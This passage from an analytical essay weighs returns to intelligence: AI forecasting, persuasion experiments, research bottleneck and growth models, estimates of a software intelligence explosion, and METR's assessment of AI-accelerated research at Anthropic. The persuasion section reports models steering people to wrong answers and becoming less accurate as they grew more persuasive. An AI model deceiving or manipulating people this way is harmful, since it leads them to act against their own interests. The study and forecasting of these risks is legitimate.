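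Reeves also argues that a plateau in forecasting would be weak evidence about intelligence in other areas. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a board game of pure luck that no machine can play better than a child. He is right if the plateau comes from irreducible error. But a low ceiling on forecasting would still limit what an agent could achieve in politics or war, because it would have more trouble carrying out plans whose consequences it can't foresee.

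### A measured gain in a chaotic system

Hurricanes are a cleaner test of forecasting than geopolitics, because meteorologists have long records and measure errors in miles. Hurricanes are also a standard example of chaos. Google DeepMind published a hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's November 2026 article *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*.

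An extra day is a large gain. In the made-up weather system described earlier, doubling the precision of the thermometers also added a day. DeepMind's model starts from much the same observations as the older models, so some of the error that looked like chaos came from how those models processed the data.

DeepMind's model also did better than human experts who had good tools. Michael Lowry's September 2026 article *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* compares it with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, whose staff consult many models, including this one. In the 2026 season up to September 6, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days, so the forecasters would have done better on paths by copying it. It predicted storms' strength about as well as they did.

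This shows that people can overestimate irreducible error even in a field where they know the underlying physics. The gain is limited, since one extra day is valuable for an evacuation but far short of what forecasting next year's hurricanes would require. Nor does the result refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction concerns geopolitics. Weather models can learn from decades of detailed records, and publishing a forecast doesn't change a storm's course.

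### Persuasion

The second half of the prediction is harder to test, because it concerns persuading people to act against their own interests. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study in which some people only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, while others could give a £20 bonus to charity. People lose nothing by changing their minds in an experiment, and they often give to charity without any pressure. Researchers can't ethically let an AI talk people out of their savings, so most of the evidence comes from tests with similarly low stakes.

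In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online with each other or with GPT-4. When the AI received basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64.4 percent of the comparisons that were not tied. Without those facts it had no clear advantage. The study shows that an AI from 2023 could beat ordinary, untrained people.

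Human experts are a tougher comparison. In *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Role-Playing Large Language Models and Human Experts on Polarized U.S. Political Issues* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues tested written political messages on 4,955 Americans. Messages from GPT-4, a model now several generations old, were about as persuasive as those from human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues.

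*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the self-interest condition. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. The experiment had 1,242 participants. Quiz takers followed the AI about 68 percent of the time and the human persuaders about 60 percent. When the persuader pushed a wrong answer, the AI succeeded about 46 percent of the time and the humans about 35 percent.

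The people who chose wrong answers lost money, so the AI got them to act against their interests. But the stakes were small, and they thought their answers were right. Deceiving someone about a trivia question is much easier than persuading them to do something they know will hurt them. The human persuaders had a financial motive but no special training, so the experiment doesn't show how AI would compare with a professional fraudster.

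*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on what makes an AI persuasive, in which nearly 77,000 people talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Ten times as much training compute went with a gain of about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. At that rate, another ten points would require roughly two million times as much compute. Training a model specifically to persuade helped more, raising its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the conversation to the individual helped much less.

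The pattern is similar for single messages. In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025), another team led by Hackenburg tested 24 models on about 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models less than a tenth of their size, and much of that advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model does both reliably, making it larger does little to improve a short message.

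These results show small returns to greater capability, so they support Narayanan and Kapoor more than the comparisons with humans do. But special training made models more persuasive, so ordinary models had not reached the limit of what a conversation can achieve. The most persuasive models in the *Science* experiments succeeded largely by filling their replies with factual claims, and they became less accurate as they became more persuasive. A human campaigner can't produce that many relevant claims, true or false, in a few seconds, so speed and recall may give AI an advantage even if its arguments are no cleverer.

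*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. That was premature for forecasting, because professionals and bots were still level in the summer of 2026. In persuasion, AI has beaten ordinary people and matched experts at writing short messages, but nobody has compared it with skilled people, such as confidence tricksters and cult leaders, at winning someone's trust over months and then asking for a large sacrifice. An AI could do this with a million people at once, so it might gain a great deal of influence without being more persuasive than a skilled human.

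## How much faster would science and the economy move?

Persuasion and forecasting take little more than information and words, but curing a disease or building a factory also takes laboratories, materials and other people's permission. Amodei nevertheless expects AI at the level of his "country of geniuses" to fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He rejects both the view that such an AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the view that it would add very little. He thinks five things limit what intelligence can achieve, but that intelligent agents can eventually find ways around some of them.

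| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones | Learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
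| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies that attract each other is chaotic | Very little, in the general case |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials slow down new drugs | Improve the trial system, or run trials where there is less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

### Why biology might reward more intelligence

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Many are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, which edits genes. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if the field had many more talented researchers. He sees three signs that biology is short of ingenuity.

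The same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. If 30 major discoveries were spread at random across 10,000 equally good laboratories, there would be only about a 4 percent chance that at least one laboratory would make two or more. But success also brings money, equipment and the best students, so a second discovery may owe as much to those as to the scientist's ability.

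Amodei also points out that people could often have made the discoveries years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Part of that delay came from a shortage of data. Biologists recognised CRISPR as part of an immune system in 2005, when they matched its sequences to viral genomes, and they couldn't have done this until the databases held enough of those genomes.

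The remaining sign is that successful projects were often scrappy or an afterthought, which suggests that ideas mattered more than money. This would be stronger evidence if we knew how many scrappy projects failed. If biology has a hundred scrappy projects for every well-funded one, most discoveries will come from the scrappy ones even if each is much less likely to succeed.

Amodei settles on a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because experiments take time and some have to wait for others. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year but open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. This is because a delay of several months uses up much of a single year, while over ten years a huge number of projects can get through the same delay in parallel.

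### Could thinking replace experiments?

Some people think a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than this. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues this in detail. It compares the time experiments take to the time a driver spends inside a shop, which a faster car can't shorten.

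However, a good enough thinker can often shorten experiments. It may find the answer in old data, choose a faster test, run many tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

Suppose a biologist has 1,000 molecules, exactly one of which kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time could take 19 years. If the biologist instead tests a mixture of half the remaining candidates each week, they find the right one in ten weeks. A cleverer biologist prepares ten mixtures at once and puts each molecule into a different combination of them. There are 1,024 combinations, so the set of mixtures that kill the bacterium identifies the molecule after one week, as long as the molecules don't interfere with each other.

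Better thinking has cut the work from 19 years to a week, but it can't remove that last week of testing unless the biologist already knows enough to identify the molecule. Testing whether a drug harms people who take it for ten years would take ten years.

General relativity is the supplement's best example of doing without new data. Astronomers tested the theory during an eclipse in 1919, but careful physicists didn't need to wait for the result, because the theory already explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not explain.

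However, physics may be a poor guide to biology. General relativity fits into a few lines of equations that apply to every planet. How a cell works depends on billions of years of evolutionary accidents that no theory predicts. Someone who understood physics perfectly would still have to examine a mouse to learn which genes it has. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that computation alone can't produce a "virtual cell", a simulation accurate enough to replace experiments, because biologists first need to learn much more from real cells. Even in *E. coli*, one of the most studied bacteria, nobody knows what hundreds of the genes do.

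This reply shows that a superintelligence would need data about living things, but not that it would need as much new data as people do. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that nobody has examined in a laboratory, but it was trained on well over 100,000 shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring. Nobody knows how many other questions could be answered from existing data.

According to the supplement, even extremely intelligent minds would sometimes have to wait for results, though they would work on whatever was causing the wait. People did this in the Human Genome Project, where most of the mapping happened in the last two years with improved methods. The project finished only two years (13 percent) ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million (10 percent) under its $3 billion budget, but a project that had started with the final methods would have saved much more time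 and money.

### A model of research with bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones has tried to put numbers on Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence". Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. "Machines" include microscopes and buildings as well as AI. Three quantities determine how much AI speeds up progress: the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks, θ. If *r* is the output of a task, then

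progress ∝ (average of *r*<sup>θ</sup> over all tasks)<sup>1/θ</sup>

When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and high output on one task makes up for low output on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. Suppose two tasks each have an output of 1, so both averages are 1. If one output rises to a million, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean stays below 2.

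A research project has a θ of −1 if its tasks happen one after another and doubling spending on a task halves the time it takes. For example, a project of this kind that takes 30 months and costs $3 million might spend 10 months and $1 million on machine tasks, and 20 months and $2 million on human tasks. Jones uses the same one-third share for machines because wages make up about two thirds of research spending in official statistics.

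If the machines become 1 percent more productive, the project can do the same machine work for $10,000 less, which is a third of a percent of its budget. In the model, progress rises in proportion to the budget, so reinvesting the $10,000 speeds up progress by a third of a percent. It hardly matters which tasks get the money, because the project had already divided its budget so that an extra dollar was equally useful on every task. The elasticity of progress to machine intelligence, meaning the percentage gain in progress from a 1 percent gain in machine productivity, therefore equals the machines' share of spending, which can never exceed 1.

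For larger improvements the effect is weaker, because the project needs to spend less and less of its budget on machines as they improve. If they become infinitely productive, their 10 months and their $1 million both disappear. Spending the full $3 million on the human tasks cuts those from 20 months to 13.3, so the project is 2.25 times as fast as before. The same arithmetic gives Jones's other results:

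| What machines do infinitely well | Original time and cost of the remaining tasks | New length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 25 months, $2.5 million | 20.8 months | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 20 months, $2 million | 13.3 months | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 15 months, $1.5 million | 7.5 months | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 2 months, $200,000 | 4 days | 225 |

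The range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters much more than how well it does them. A tenfold speed-up, which Jones uses as the threshold for "transformative" AI, requires machines to take over about half of the human tasks, even if they are infinitely productive at everything they do. If they take over 80 percent, they only need to become about ten times as productive.

Amodei's tenfold speed-up is consistent with this model if AI takes over most of what biologists do. Amodei expects AI to do this partly by controlling laboratory robots and partly by telling people which experiments to run. But people still take time to carry out an AI's instructions, so that work remains a human task in Jones's model.

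### What the limits of 2.25 and 225 depend on

The speed-up limit of 225 requires telescopes, centrifuges and buildings to become infinitely productive along with the AI. If half of the machine tasks do not improve, the hypothetical project still has 7 months and $700,000 of its original work left, and the speed-up falls to about 18.

The limits also depend on θ. Perfecting all the machine tasks speeds up progress 2.25 times at θ = −1, 3.4 times with weaker bottlenecks (θ = −0.5) and 1.5 times with the strongest possible bottlenecks. Jones takes −1 from an earlier study he co-wrote, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that it was negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. That study compared teams of people with different abilities, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when machines improve. θ may also be different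 in AI research, where *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that thinking can replace other inputs more easily than in the fields economists have studied.

Jones offers a simpler argument for strong bottlenecks. He would need a lifetime to calculate by hand one of the large regressions that economists now use, and his computer does it in a minute. But economists have not learned about the economy thousands of times faster as a result.

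Most importantly, the limits assume that the set of tasks stays the same. An AI in this model can become infinitely good at its own tasks, but it can never make the others unnecessary. Real researchers often eliminate tasks. For example, biologists used to learn a protein's shape by growing a crystal of it and X-raying the crystal, which could take months or years, but for many proteins they can now use AlphaFold's prediction instead. If a smarter AI could make half of the human tasks in the imaginary project unnecessary, the project would become nine times as fast, rather than 2.25 times. The 2.25 limit therefore applies only if the AI can't redesign the research process.

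Redesign has limits too. For example, a company can't decide to skip the clinical trial its drug needs. New tools can also create new work for people, which may be why humans still do a large share of the important tasks in particle physics after decades of enormous improvements in computing.

Jones's multiples describe the initial jump in progress. If ideas become harder to find as a field advances, the gains shrink later. They may also be smaller across the whole economy, because overall growth depends heavily on the industries that improve most slowly. But even small multiples matter over a long time. US productivity has grown by about 1.8 percent a year, and a multiple of 1.44 would raise that to 2.6 percent. Over 150 years, living standards would rise about 15-fold at 1.8 percent and almost 50-fold at 2.6 percent.

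### When the physical world can't keep up

Economies may have a similar bottleneck. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides production into a physical sector, which acts on the world, and an intelligence sector, which works out how to act well. A restaurant, for example, needs both a cook and a recipe, and one cook can't serve a thousand tables even with a better recipe.

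In their main scenario the two sectors are complements, so neither can easily replace the other. Output is an average of the same kind as Jones's, with an exponent of about −0.67. If intelligence grows without limit while the physical sector stays the same size, output approaches a ceiling. Near that ceiling, the economy can grow only as fast as its physical sector.

Capital could be slow to accumulate. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months, while the capital used in the US economy grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024. At those rates, the price of AI would halve about 40 times in the roughly 20 years it takes capital to double.

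Gains can still be large even if output eventually saturates. With an exponent of −0.67, the ceiling is 2.8 times current output if the physical sector earns half of all income today, and 11 times if it earns a fifth. Elevenfold growth in a few decades would be a very large return to intelligence by any ordinary standard, even if the economy then slowed down.

There is a ceiling only if the two sectors are complements, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu borrow their exponent from estimates of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines. If intelligence can replace physical inputs more easily than that, as when a video call replaces a flight, the ceiling is higher. If the sectors are close enough substitutes, there is no ceiling. People also find more substitutes when they have longer to look. For example, estimates of how easily other inputs can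 replace energy are low over short periods but considerably higher over longer ones.

Their argument also works only if physical capital keeps growing slowly after AI becomes abundant. Industrial robot prices give some support for this. They fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, far more slowly than AI prices, and the decline has been slowing. But people designed and built those robots, and physical capital might grow much faster if AI could do most of that work.

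### Models in which growth explodes

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys what happens in growth models if machines can replace workers in production, including the production of more machines. Today, extra machines are of limited use without people to operate them. If machines can operate themselves, a factory that builds robots can use them to build more factories, and output can grow as fast as the machines multiply. If engineers also keep improving the machines, so that each new robot builds more robots per year than older ones did, the growth rate keeps rising.

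Scarce land and minerals would slow this down, but perhaps not by much. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income today. In one of the models, if technology improves by 1 percent a year and resources keep a 5 percent share of income, fully automating production raises long-run growth from 1.5 percent to 20 percent a year.

Automating research alone has less certain effects, as this selection of the survey's scenarios shows:

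| What AI automates | Conditions | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | No scarce natural resources | Keeps accelerating |
| Production | Scarce resources that other inputs can partly replace | Faster but steady |
| Research | Ideas quickly become harder to find | Somewhat faster |
| Research | Ideas become harder to find only slowly | Explodes |
| Research | Experiments have to happen one after another | Somewhat faster, up to a cap |
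| Both | Most conditions | Explodes |

Ideas get harder to find as technology improves. The usual estimate for the whole economy is that each time technology doubles, research effort has to increase about eightfold to keep growth steady. In these models, doubling technology only roughly doubles output, and with it the machines available for research, so growth slows unless the population also grows. Even so, a temporary burst of research could lead to machines that automate production, which would then accelerate growth.

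Trammell and Korinek's most explosive cases assume that machines can do physical work, while Kording and Marinescu get saturation by assuming that they mostly can't, so their findings don't contradict each other. Whether intelligence can bring explosive growth may therefore depend largely on whether it can produce cheap and capable robots.

### Productivity and drug trials so far

Economic statistics up to 2025 show no such acceleration. The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth and found that growth was not speeding up and that information technology's share of capital was not rising rapidly. Trammell and Korinek report that extending his analysis to 2025 doesn't change the conclusions. Even a rise in growth wouldn't by itself show that AI was making people more productive, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside it does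 so.

These figures mainly reflect AI's effect on everyday work. Even if AI has already made scientists faster, their discoveries will take years to reach products and factories.

Drug development shows the delay more directly. OpenAI puts the median clinical development time for innovative drugs at 8.3 years, and the whole path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company Insilico Medicine found with AI, entered human trials around the start of 2022. If it works and moves at the median pace, it would be approved in about 2030.

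If AI reduced everything before clinical trials to a single day, a typical drug would arrive only 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. Faster regulators would not help much either. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has cut its average review from 26.6 months to 9.9, while trials have become longer.

AI could still greatly increase the number of new drugs. Only 7.9 percent of drugs that enter Phase 1 trials win approval. If better design raised that to 40 percent, the same number of drugs entering Phase 1 would lead to about five times as many approvals, even if no trial became shorter. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* criticises Amodei for confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed, since researchers still have to recruit patients and follow them over time, however good the drug is.

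Amodei argues in his essay that many trials are slow because they test drugs that barely work, so better drugs could make trials faster. As a rule of thumb, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients to show that the drug works, and recruiting fewer patients takes less time. He points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved within nine months. But those trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus. A trial of a drug that slows a lung disease over several years can't finish that fast, even if the drug works very well.

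### Low returns or slow adoption?

Amodei has admitted that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. Slow adoption would produce this shortfall even if extra intelligence could achieve a lot.

Until adoption has spread, economists can't tell from national productivity figures alone whether AI helps a few firms a lot or many firms a little. Suppose 5 percent of firms in one country use AI and become 20 percent more productive, while half the firms in another use it and become 2 percent more productive. If the firms are equally large, productivity rises by 1 percent in both countries. Once every firm uses AI, the gain will be 20 percent in the first country and 2 percent in the second.

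Kording and Marinescu cite a survey from late 2024 in which Americans who used generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their working time, or 1.4 percent when averaged across all workers. A Danish study found savings of about 3 percent among users. Kording and Marinescu consider these small numbers consistent with saturation. They also cite a report that only 5 percent of firms had successfully introduced custom AI tools, and suggest that this too may be a sign of saturation. But a firm's failure to introduce a tool doesn't show how useful the tool would have been. As they note, technology usually spreads slowly because of institutional inertia and the need for investment and training. The AI in these surveys was also much weaker than today's.

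Studies of particular tasks found much larger gains, of 15 to 56 percent. The difference could mean that AI will transform work once people use it for everything, or that other parts of the job are bottlenecks. If a task takes up a tenth of someone's week and AI makes them 56 percent more productive at it, they save less than 4 percent of the week.

Believers in explosive growth can also point to Trammell and Korinek's argument that economic data would give very little warning if automated research set off the explosion. The absence of a visible effect therefore can't rule out an imminent explosion, but it isn't evidence for one either.

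It would be more informative to follow firms and laboratories that adopted AI early and reorganised their work around it. As the models improve, their gains should keep growing if slow adoption is the main problem, but level off if the returns are low or something else is the bottleneck.

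## Does more intelligence speed up the making of intelligence?

AI companies were among the first firms to reorganise their work around AI, and they use it to improve AI itself. How well this works matters more for takeoff than any other return to intelligence, because it determines how soon the other returns arrive. If each doubling of AI capability cut drug development time by only 5 percent, ten doublings would cut it by 40 percent. At one doubling a year, that improvement would take ten years. If AI did the AI research and each doubling took less time than the last, it might take a little over three. Modest returns in medicine or business could then add up to a large change within a few years.

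### The reactor and the toolmakers

Yudkowsky's 2013 question about the returns on reinvested cognition grew out of his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each split causes slightly fewer than one more on average, and grows exponentially if it causes slightly more than one. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor the average was about 1.0006, which was enough for exponential growth. Similarly, an AI would take off if each improvement it made to itself led to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size.

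Hanson replied that innovation rarely works like this. Economies grow through many small innovations, whose makers constantly buy, copy and borrow from each other. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools were so good at improving one another that it expected to outgrow the rest of the economy. The closest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which invented the computer mouse in the 1960s and used its own software to build better software, but it never left the rest of the computer industry behind. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools hardly changed the most important part of the loop, the engineers' brains, whereas an AI that redesigns itself would change that part too.

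If ten equally good AI laboratories share all their ideas and one doubles its research output, the field produces eleven units of research instead of ten, and every laboratory advances 10 percent faster. If they share nothing, that laboratory doubles its own pace and keeps the whole gain, but it has to do without the others' ideas. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against the fear that one project will get far ahead of everyone else. It is weaker against an intelligence explosion across the whole field, because all ten laboratories can automate their research.

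### How long the next doubling takes

Researchers now usually put Yudkowsky's question in terms of *r*, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort. Software is twice as efficient if it achieves the same result with half the computing. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so twice as much research gets done each month. But the easiest ideas have gone, and the next doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

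time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

If *r* is 2, the next doubling needs about 1.41 times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers finish it in 0.71 times as long, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.69 times as much work and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If *r* is exactly 1, the work and the workforce both double, so each doubling takes the same time.

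The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | about 18,000 years |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |
| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 2.5 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. For any *r* above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time (41 months if *r* is 2). That can't happen, so *r* must fall at some point as software approaches the best that the chips allow. Nobody knows how many doublings remain before then.

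### What the estimates of *r* rest on

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. A later paper from the research organisation Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, the lowest and highest values in the table, with a median of 1.2. It estimates that software progress would jump to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace once AI can do all the research, with a median of 8. It puts the probability that progress would then keep accelerating, at least for a while, at about 60 percent.

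The estimate is based on how fast the research effort behind AI has grown and how fast the software has improved. It is then adjusted for shortages of computing power and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. If software becomes 64 times as efficient while cumulative research effort grows 16-fold, efficiency has doubled six times and effort four times, so *r* is 6/4, or 1.5.

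Deciding what to count as research effort is much harder. If the field also had far more chips for experiments, and research inputs truly grew 256-fold, then the same six doublings came from eight doublings of inputs, and *r* is 0.75. This estimate implies a slowdown instead of an explosion, even though the software progress is the same.

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes attempts to estimate the returns to research on several kinds of software. The group found that frequent, long-running data on software research are rare. Computer chess is an exception, partly because the developers of the engine Stockfish test proposed changes in thousands of games and keep the results. But a chess engine close to perfect play has little room to improve, so its returns may be a poor guide to those for software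 that writes other software.

For AI itself, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1. The essay also describes the available measures of research inputs and outputs as very imperfect. An experiment could avoid some of these problems. For example, a company could randomly give some research teams extra AI assistance and others extra chips, then compare how much each group improved the software.

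Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper worries that readers will still take its formal presentation as evidence that the estimates constrain the forecast. That worry is reasonable, because a range whose ends correspond to 2.5 years and 18,000 years in the simple model above doesn't rule out much. The estimates do show that the increasing difficulty of finding ideas isn't enough to dismiss an explosion, because the formula already includes it.

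### Ideas multiply but chips do not

The most serious objection to the simple model is that AI research needs experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train a model to test it, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of chips. In Jones's model of research bottlenecks, the same limit applies to science in general.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace chips. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a model in which

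speed of software progress ∝ *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>

where *L* is research labour, by people or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling both doubles the speed of progress. Ten times as much labour with the same chips makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast.

In the loop, twice as many AI researchers on the same chips therefore do only 1.46 times as much useful research, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above about 1.8. This threshold is for values of *r* that ignore the shortage of chips, so it doesn't apply to Forethought's median of 1.2, which already allows for one. If labour and chips can't replace each other at all, extra researchers add nothing once every chip is busy, as in the laboratory with one microscope.

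One reply is that better software also lets experiments use less computing. If a new method trains a model of the same quality with half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many such experiments. If this held for every experiment, *C* would effectively double along with *L*, and the limited supply of chips would no longer weaken the loop. It doesn't hold for ideas whose benefits appear only in the largest models, because a company's largest training run tends to use as many chips as the company can spare, however efficient the software is.

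A company can also get more from its chips by wasting fewer runs. An AI that finds a bug before a week-long run starts saves a week of computing, and one that recognises a failing run on its first day saves six days. Once few runs are wasted, little is left to save. Better researchers also choose better experiments, and this leaves the most room for further gains.

### What better taste is worth

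AI researchers call the ability to choose experiments well "research taste". It can substitute for computing power. If one researcher's ideas succeed twice as often as another's, and the successes are equally valuable, the first needs half as much computing power to make the same progress.

As in the one-microscope laboratory, the gains from a higher success rate end once every experiment succeeds. To make further gains, a researcher has to find experiments that yield more information when they succeed, or work out the answer without an experiment, and nobody knows how much either could help.

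Anyone forecasting an intelligence explosion has to assume a value for research taste beyond the best human's, which no one can measure because no such researcher has existed. A natural method is to use the gap between ordinary and outstanding human researchers as a unit and extrapolate beyond the best human. One scenario in Forethought's paper ends with AI researchers that think 120 times as fast as people, and each is about three times as far ahead of the top human expert as that expert is ahead of a median one.

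That describes a distance, and a model still has to convert the distance into progress. Suppose the best human researchers learn four times as much from each experiment as median ones. Three more gaps of the same size could mean either of two things:

| How the gap continues | Median human | Best human | AI three gaps above the best | AI's lead over the best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount added each time | 1 | 4 | 13 | 3.25 times |
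| The same multiple each time | 1 | 4 | 256 | 64 times |

With the smaller lead, the AI's taste helps as much as having a little over three times as many chips, but that benefit soon runs out. With the larger lead, the chip shortage won't matter for a long time. Data about human researchers can't show which lead is right, because both rows fit the same two people. The assumed lead is a direct estimate of the returns to intelligence past the human level, and someone who already believes those returns are large will naturally choose the multiple. A forecast of an explosion that depends on superhuman taste therefore isn't independent evidence for large returns.

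### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much AI was speeding up the leading companies' research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

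METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on an index of scores from many tests, which Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

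The result depends a good deal on how one analyses the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The result also assumes that each point on the index represents the same amount of real improvement. If a point takes less improvement to gain now than it did two years ago, scores can rise faster without faster progress. This is harder to check because scores on many of the tests are close to the maximum.

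The evidence for acceleration is stronger inside the company than outside it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at publicly available models might see a steady pace with one jump, at the release of Claude Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models make that reading untenable. The result also exceeded some forecasts, including Greenblatt's, which was for a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

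METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which could redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the information could do that, Anthropic has at least some ideas that its rivals lack, which counts against the part of Hanson's argument that relies on developers sharing ideas.

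### Anthropic's threshold

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a company can meet this threshold without observing anything new, because the policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

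Anthropic based its decision on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. That judgment is compatible with the decision, which concerned the company's plans rather than one model. But the announcement is weaker evidence about AI's present effect than it may sound, and Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

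People who have seen the private data disagree about whether research had reached the doubled pace by July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

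### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

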